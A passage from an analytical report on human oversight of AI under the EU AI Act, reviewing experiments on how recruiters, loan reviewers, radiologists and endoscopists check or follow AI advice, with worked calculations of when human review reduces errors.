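The same article reports that doctors who could use a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. Training may explain the much larger gain in Pakistan, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests this. But the doctors in Pakistan started from a much lower score, which left them far more room to improve.

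Trained doctors also missed some of the benefit of AI. In the trial of AI access, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, or never asked for it. A course that teaches people only to distrust AI could make this worse, as the Estonian text apparently did.

The four experiments that named their AI mostly used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so staff have fewer errors to catch but also less practice at catching them. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI face a similar problem, because most of the scans they see are normal.

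### Literacy as support for other duties

Defenders of Article 4 can reply that it was never meant to protect people by itself. The Commission describes it as reinforcing the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight, and as indirectly protecting the people AI affects by helping organisations apply the rest of the Act. Cabral similarly distinguishes the general knowledge that all staff who work with AI need from the specialised knowledge that a person needs to oversee a particular high-risk system. That person also needs the authority and support to act on that knowledge. High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or those that are part of certain regulated products.

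This is a sensible division of labour. An employee who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a source has no reason to check one, and is unlikely to report the problem to anyone who could fix it. General training can supply that knowledge cheaply, even if it doesn't make the employee a reliable checker. On this view, a literacy course should be judged by whether it makes the other safeguards work better.

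Many of the duties that literacy is meant to support do not yet apply. The amendments that weakened Article 4 also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the Act requires a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants to support its staff's AI literacy, but not to give a competent person the authority to overrule the system.

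Much everyday use of AI will never fall under those rules. CMS explains that using Microsoft's Copilot to draft, summarise or translate documents is not high-risk, while building a Copilot agent that scores job candidates may be. No one is assigned to oversee an employee who pastes a figure invented by AI into a report, so catching the error depends mostly on the employee's AI literacy.

The Bundesnetzagentur argues that organisations themselves benefit from having AI-literate staff, who can make informed decisions and get the most out of AI. If so, many firms would train people even without a law, which is an argument for the Commission's original proposal. But a firm has more reason to prevent mistakes that hurt the firm, as a false claim in an advertisement might, than mistakes that hurt someone else, such as a good applicant whom the software ranked too low and who never finds out why.

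The defence also needs evidence that nobody has yet produced. None of these experiments compared trained and untrained people overseeing an AI system at work. An employer could start by copying the experimenters' method, mixing a few known errors with correct answers in a practice version of the tool and recording which answers staff accept or reject. This would test for both over-reliance and under-reliance, and would be closer to a pilot's simulator check than an attendance record is. Article 4 allows this but does not require it.

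## Human review of AI recommendations in hiring and lending

The EU AI Act requires more of people who review an AI's recommendations about jobs or loans than of other staff. Such review is already common in hiring. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

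### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

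For listed uses such as hiring and credit, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that buys credit-scoring software in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. In most cases where it allows such decisions, it also gives them a right to have a person intervene.

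Neither article requires firms to test their reviewers, though Article 26 appears to require that reviewers be competent. A bank will therefore not have to show that its reviewers can spot a bad credit decision. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can see whether a firm assigned and trained someone to oversee a system, but not whether that person can do it.

### A discriminatory AI and a fair one

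The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human review in an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited more than 500 members of the public to play the applicants. To imitate a job, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To imitate a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

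The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades for each applicant, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

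Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

This weak influence still changed whom professionals chose. Working alone, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce their bias over nationality.

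The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. For example, those who had said beforehand that they preferred men were more likely to choose men. This effect was about as strong with either AI as without one, so neither AI made people's biases more influential, but even the fair AI did not stop people from acting on them.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time instead of overriding it, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who worked alone. That doesn't mean they should have followed the generic AI, because some of its accuracy came from using gender and nationality.

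The 55% figure may not apply to a real bank or employer, because most jobs are very different from adding up numbers. But inexperience probably doesn't explain the result, since more than half of the professionals often used decision-support software at work. The AI wasn't opaque to them either, because they could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. These interviewees put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

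### Following the AI 90% of the time

People followed the AI's recommendations much more closely in an American experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The participants came from an online panel, and most were not experienced recruiters.

For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Four had similar qualifications, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left him out had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

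The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. For the moderate bias, they copied the preferences of three real language models. For the severe bias, the AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. They also tested both biases in reverse. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
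|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Wilson says in the University of Washington summary that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. But the table shows that people resisted even the severe bias only slightly.

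Following the AI was fairly reasonable here. The four qualified men were about equally good, so participants lost little by using its recommendations to choose among them. Participants also saw only one set of candidates from each version of the AI. Someone who sees it recommend two White men for one job cannot tell whether it would do the same for the next ten jobs. Real reviewers have the same problem if they check one application at a time.

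Doubting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When it was severely biased against White candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45% less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Half the participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, like those used in workplace bias training, before they chose candidates. Their choices seemed to follow stereotypes less, with shifts of about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The test may be worth studying further, but employers should not rely on it yet.

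People followed the AI much more often in one experiment than in the other. The European professionals compared applicants who differed from each other, and their pay depended on choosing well. The Americans chose between similar candidates under time pressure for a fixed fee. Any of these differences might explain the gap, but nobody has tested this. In both experiments, the AI's bias affected the final choices.

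### Recruiters who improved on the AI

The best evidence for human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied how Jobindex recruiters found candidates for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

For each job, an AI suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through these suggestions and then search for more candidates, or skip the suggestions and do all the searching themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job. The search results did not show names, photos or gender.

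Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contacted 8 in every 1,000 women and 10 in every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 1 means recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.70 |
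| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's suggestions | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions | 0.85 |
| Of these, chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters improved on the AI. In the jobs where they looked at its list, its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, while the people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Their choices also became more balanced as they looked more closely, with the ratio rising from 0.65 for the suggestions they saw to 0.74 for those they clicked on and 0.79 for those they contacted.

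Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together were fairer than recruiters alone. This is less certain, because recruiters decided when to use the AI, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 in the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at them, and 0.699 across all jobs. A rough weighted average gives the ratio for the 21,695 jobs where they did not look:

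(58,765 × 0.699 − 37,070 × 0.710) / 21,695 ≈ 0.68

The AI's own suggestions were about 0.03 more balanced in the jobs where recruiters consulted it. The apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI is only 0.04, so differences between the jobs could explain most of it.

The ratio also does not account for qualifications. If many of the vacancies were for electricians, recruiters would contact fewer women even if they treated every electrician equally. Jobindex does not know who was hired. But candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the selection was more balanced, so greater balance did not seem to make matches worse.

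These recruiters were responsible for the whole list of candidates and could search for people the AI had missed. A loan officer who can only approve or reject an AI's recommendation has less opportunity to improve on it.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's AI says yes or no to 1,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every application, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs:

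errors fixed = 0.40 × 50 = 20

errors made = 0.05 × 950 = 47.5, or about 48

The bank ends up with about 78 wrong decisions instead of 50. The reviewer is much more likely to override a wrong output than a correct one, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

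*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

which is the same as:

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, but the reviewer's ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8. This reviewer would help only if the AI were wrong in more than one case in nine.

A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. If it errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer's ratio has to exceed 99 for review to improve the results. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors could wrongly override no more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs. Errors may also become harder to catch. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

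The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If fixing an error prevents three times as much harm as a wrong override causes, the 20 corrections offset the harm from 60 wrong overrides, and review is worthwhile. The required ratio falls from 19 to about 6.3.

But the bank and its customers may weigh the errors differently. A bank may lose more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer, but a good customer who is turned away may lose a home. If the bank tells its reviewers to concentrate on checking the AI's approvals, the reviewers may save the bank money without helping anyone the AI wrongly refused.

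Reviewers can also do better if they have information the AI lacks. For example, a reviewer who phones a loan applicant may learn that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. Such information could help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without overriding more of its correct recommendations. With only the data the AI used, they would have to analyze that data better than the AI did.

The bank could also send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI marks 100 applications as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. The required ratio is now 70/30, or about 2.3, which the same reviewer easily exceeds:

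errors fixed = 0.40 × 30 = 12

errors made = 0.05 × 70 = 3.5

Total errors fall from 50 to about 42, and the reviewer does a tenth of the work. This depends on the AI identifying which cases are difficult for it, and the EDPS warns that many automated systems cannot do this reliably.

This calculation doesn't capture discrimination well. In the American experiment, choosing any of the four qualified men was reasonable, so no single choice was an error. The harm appears only when someone compares many decisions, so even an excellent reviewer of individual applications could miss it.

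### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, but the promise of a human check makes a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to check it. Willis makes a similar argument about financial education.

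Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight would work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising.

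The experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers, although the Danish recruiters are a counterexample. But the experiments cannot show whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. Green's remedy is also hard to apply to hiring and lending, because voters do not usually approve a private bank's software.

The argument is strongest against a law that relies mainly on a human reviewer. The AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems themselves, and Article 14 presents human oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain after providers have met those requirements. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company could not escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer who cannot overturn the AI's output.

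The EDPS shares Green's concern that organisations may use a reviewer to justify a defective system. Its paper describes 12 false assumptions about human oversight.

| Subject | What people wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The system | It will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
| People working with the system | Its output does not influence their judgment. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. They have the authority to decide. They have the means to override the system. People and machines together do better than either alone. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight makes up for the system's defects. |
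| The reviewer | The reviewer knows what to do, is able to do it, and intends to protect the people affected. |

In several of the paper's examples, reviewers had the authority to question automated decisions but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Job centre advisers could change its decisions, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded them for sending out more demands.

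The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine also mentions successes, including child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a system is also difficult to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected every error and overridden nothing else, or they could have overridden the algorithm at random, which would make their review useless. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing their decisions with the correct assessments.

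### Better design and real authority

Some researchers think oversight fails mainly because organisations design the work badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective reviewer, who must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to do the job, and want to do it properly.

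The researchers gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The latter resembles sending a bank's reviewers only the doubtful loans. In these workshops, the researchers recorded what people wanted from the software but did not test whether a new design would help them catch more errors.

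To keep the AI's judgment from influencing reviewers, the EDPS suggests asking them for their own before they see it. The EDPS also recommends having two people check important decisions. Article 14 already requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features.

A second reviewer could make a large difference to the bank. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the example work independently, and the bank overrides the AI only when both disagree with it:

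share of errors caught = 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

share of correct outputs wrongly overridden = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The two reviewers' combined ratio is 64, well above the required 19. They fix 8 errors and introduce about 2 new ones, so the total falls from 50 to about 44. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because an application that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other. The bank would also have to pay two people to review 1,000 applications to remove about six errors.

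Giving reviewers real authority is necessary but may not be enough. A reviewer who fears being blamed for an override will rarely make one. Suppose such a reviewer catches 10% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1.25% of the correct outputs. The first rate is 8 times the second, as before, and the bank has about 7 more errors than it would with no review. If the bank removes the fear and the reviewer makes four times as many overrides of both kinds, the bank has about 28 more errors than it would with no review. Authority helps when the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones, which is why Article 26 also requires competence and training.

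### Testing the reviewers before deployment

The article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that, before a high-risk system goes into use, the AI Act should require randomised trials to test whether human oversight of it works. The trials would be part of the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. The article argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. In the author's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor advice from an algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

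The paper appeared while the Act was still a proposal. Article 14 of the Act now requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee systems, but it does not require a trial to prove that they can.

A bank could test its human reviewers without waiting for the law to require it. It could take a set of applications for which it knows the right answers and randomly assign them to the AI alone, a reviewer alone, or a reviewer with the AI. The results would show how many errors the reviewers catch and how many they add. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. According to the EDPS, software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted them.

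The hardest part of testing reviewers is knowing the right answers. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot easily tell which refusals were mistakes. It can plant obvious errors, such as a refusal based on a misread salary, but reviewers may be better at catching these than subtle ones. They may also be more alert if the test contains many more errors than their normal work. To test for discrimination, the bank could submit hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality and compare the decisions.

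A provider's trial also cannot guarantee that oversight will work for every customer. Reviewers who did well with ten minutes per application may do badly at an employer that allows only one minute. The EDPS therefore recommends regular outside audits of how much reviewers depend on the system and whether they have enough time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

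The Danish study shows that a firm can do part of this with its ordinary records. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs a high-risk system generates for at least six months, but not to work out from them how often their reviewers were right.

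## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

A breast screening programme learns about many of its mistakes because doctors later diagnose the cancers it missed, whereas a bank doesn't find out which applicants it was wrong to reject. The programme's reviewers are also highly trained, and some read more than 5,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year, so if expertise can make human review of AI effective, it should do so here.

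### Wrong advice from a fake AI

The best-known experiment suggested that expertise was not enough to protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. They gave each scan a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

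| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the publisher's summary. They did hardly better than the beginners when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, they did noticeably better, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

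These figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists at work. The researchers invented the suggestions, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same treatment. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so part of the drop may come from losing correct advice, as with the doctors in Pakistan.

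Sánchez describes a newer study, published in 2026 by Taib and colleagues, in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms both with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying because readers have nothing to question when a prompt is missing.

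Radiologists may defer to advice regardless of who gives it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Later studies disagree about how much experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% as normal when they used the AI and 63% when they worked alone. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

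*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast among 20 trainee radiologists. Misleading estimates of cancer risk cut the share of correct treatment recommendations from 77% to 45% among junior trainees, but the share stayed at about 90% among senior trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. However, the trainees read written descriptions of invented cases, not scans, and the misleading estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy to spot.

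Skill at the task itself seems to be the best protection, but years of experience are an unreliable measure of it. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes has to test them on cases the AI got wrong, including cancers it missed.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of radiologists working with AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI to decide which scans needed a second radiologist.

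*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), explains the procedure. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored below 10, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

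The scores separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones very well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7, one in 212 of those with scores of 8 or 9, and one in 14 of those with a score of 10. The second radiologist read only 7% of the scans, but these contained 85% of the cancers that screening found.

The full results come from two later papers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection, false positives and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, either because the last screening missed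 it or because it was not yet visible.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI met their standard but was not shown to be better on this measure. An expert panel still backed AI-supported screening in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

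Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which reproduces both percentages:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so most of the other 65 would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have come to light later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer never would have. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade early growths most likely to be harmless. The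 trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the real AI did better than the fake one

The Swedish radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and in earlier studies 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had received a score of 10. In the German experiment, the researchers had chosen the errors.

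The form of the advice also differed. A BI-RADS suggestion is an answer to accept or reject, while a risk score or a circle around a spot shows the radiologist where to look harder, and the radiologist can check it by looking. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output this easily, though no one has tested this directly.

The procedure also put human attention where it was most useful. In the bank example, reviewers did more good when they saw only the doubtful loans. In Sweden, the second radiologist read scans with a one in 14 chance of cancer instead of spending most of the day on scans that were almost certainly normal.

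The trial does not show that the Swedish radiologists resisted wrong advice, because it measured only the overall result, and the AI's help could have outweighed any harm from wrong advice. Lång and colleagues inferred that there was no harmful automation bias because false positives had not increased, but that covers only the AI's false alarms. If a radiologist relaxes after seeing a low score and misses a cancer, the only sign will be an interval cancer months later. The AI group had no more interval cancers overall, which is reassuring. Screening found fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, in the AI group (31, compared with 40), but this could easily be chance.

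### How much did the radiologists need to understand?

The 44% reduction in workload required no understanding of the AI, because the software selected which scans got a second reader. Sorting alone should not have increased the number of cancers found, since most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The radiologists must have read the scans differently because of the AI's scores and marks.

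Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to recall a woman more readily when they knew her scan was high-risk, and less readily when they knew it was low-risk. The AI Act treats automation bias as a danger that reviewers should stay aware of, but the researchers deliberately used a similar influence, with an AI whose scores were accurate enough to justify it.

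The radiologists' own skill still mattered. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was in the AI's riskiest 1%, unless it was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made. Some of those 400 women may have had cancer, but the radiologists spared most of them needless tests. To do this, they had to understand mammograms but needed to know little about how the AI worked.

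The radiologists may also have learned when to trust the AI. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust could explain the increase, but so could chance. Two earlier studies that fitted AI into the work differently found only 4% to 5% more cancers, but they also used different software. MASAI compared two whole procedures, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the scores or the radiologists' understanding of either.

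In another study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainees said they had changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI. Trainees use their skill when they reconsider a rating in light of something they missed, but they could change it out of trust in the AI without using any.

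MASAI's competence rule allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read scans alone. Lång and colleagues expect that this rule will need revision, and warn that less experienced readers might not match the trial's results. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once people know the procedure is safe.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

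The AI Act's oversight duties will eventually cover most AI medical devices, and explanations may help reviewers interpret those devices' output. Dratsch told RSNA that showing how confident the AI is and teaching users how it reasons might reduce automation bias. But the radiologists followed the fake AI's wrong suggestions even though it displayed a heatmap on the scan.

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

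| Format of the advice | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often the AI was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, not significant | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 2.5 points, not significant | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

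The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists the most. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early, but when the AI's first choice was wrong, these radiologists usually accepted it.

The step-by-step reasoning looks much better, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists had better advice to follow. Where the AI was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI made the most difference. The AI gave only four wrong answers in the step-by-step format, too few to show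 whether the reasoning helps doctors catch its errors.

A hospital choosing between explanations should therefore measure how much of the AI's wrong advice its radiologists reject with each one. Overall accuracy may rise only because the AI has improved, even if the radiologists are no better at checking it.

### Working without the AI again

A reviewer who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight growths. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months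 before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

The share of unaided colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against blaming AI alone. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that the drop was larger in clinics that had started with higher detection rates. That might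 mean skilled doctors are vulnerable too, or that those clinics had found unusually many adenomas by chance in the first three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

If the effect is real, forgetting is an unlikely cause. Doctors with decades of practice would not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Pilots' navigation skills, by contrast, seem to fade over longer periods without practice. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's prompt and searched less carefully without it. More training would do little for a doctor whose attention has slipped. Regular days without AI, with feedback on the results, might help, but nobody has tested either remedy.

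The drop also matters more in some clinics than in others. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gains 8.1 points whenever the AI is on and loses 6.0 whenever it is off. If *s* is the share of colonoscopies with AI, the clinic breaks even when:

8.1 × *s* = 6.0 × (1 − *s*), so *s* ≈ 0.43

A clinic that used AI less often than that would find fewer adenomas than before it had AI. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

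*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a contrasting study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker ones stayed the same. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but some of the AI's developers co-wrote it.

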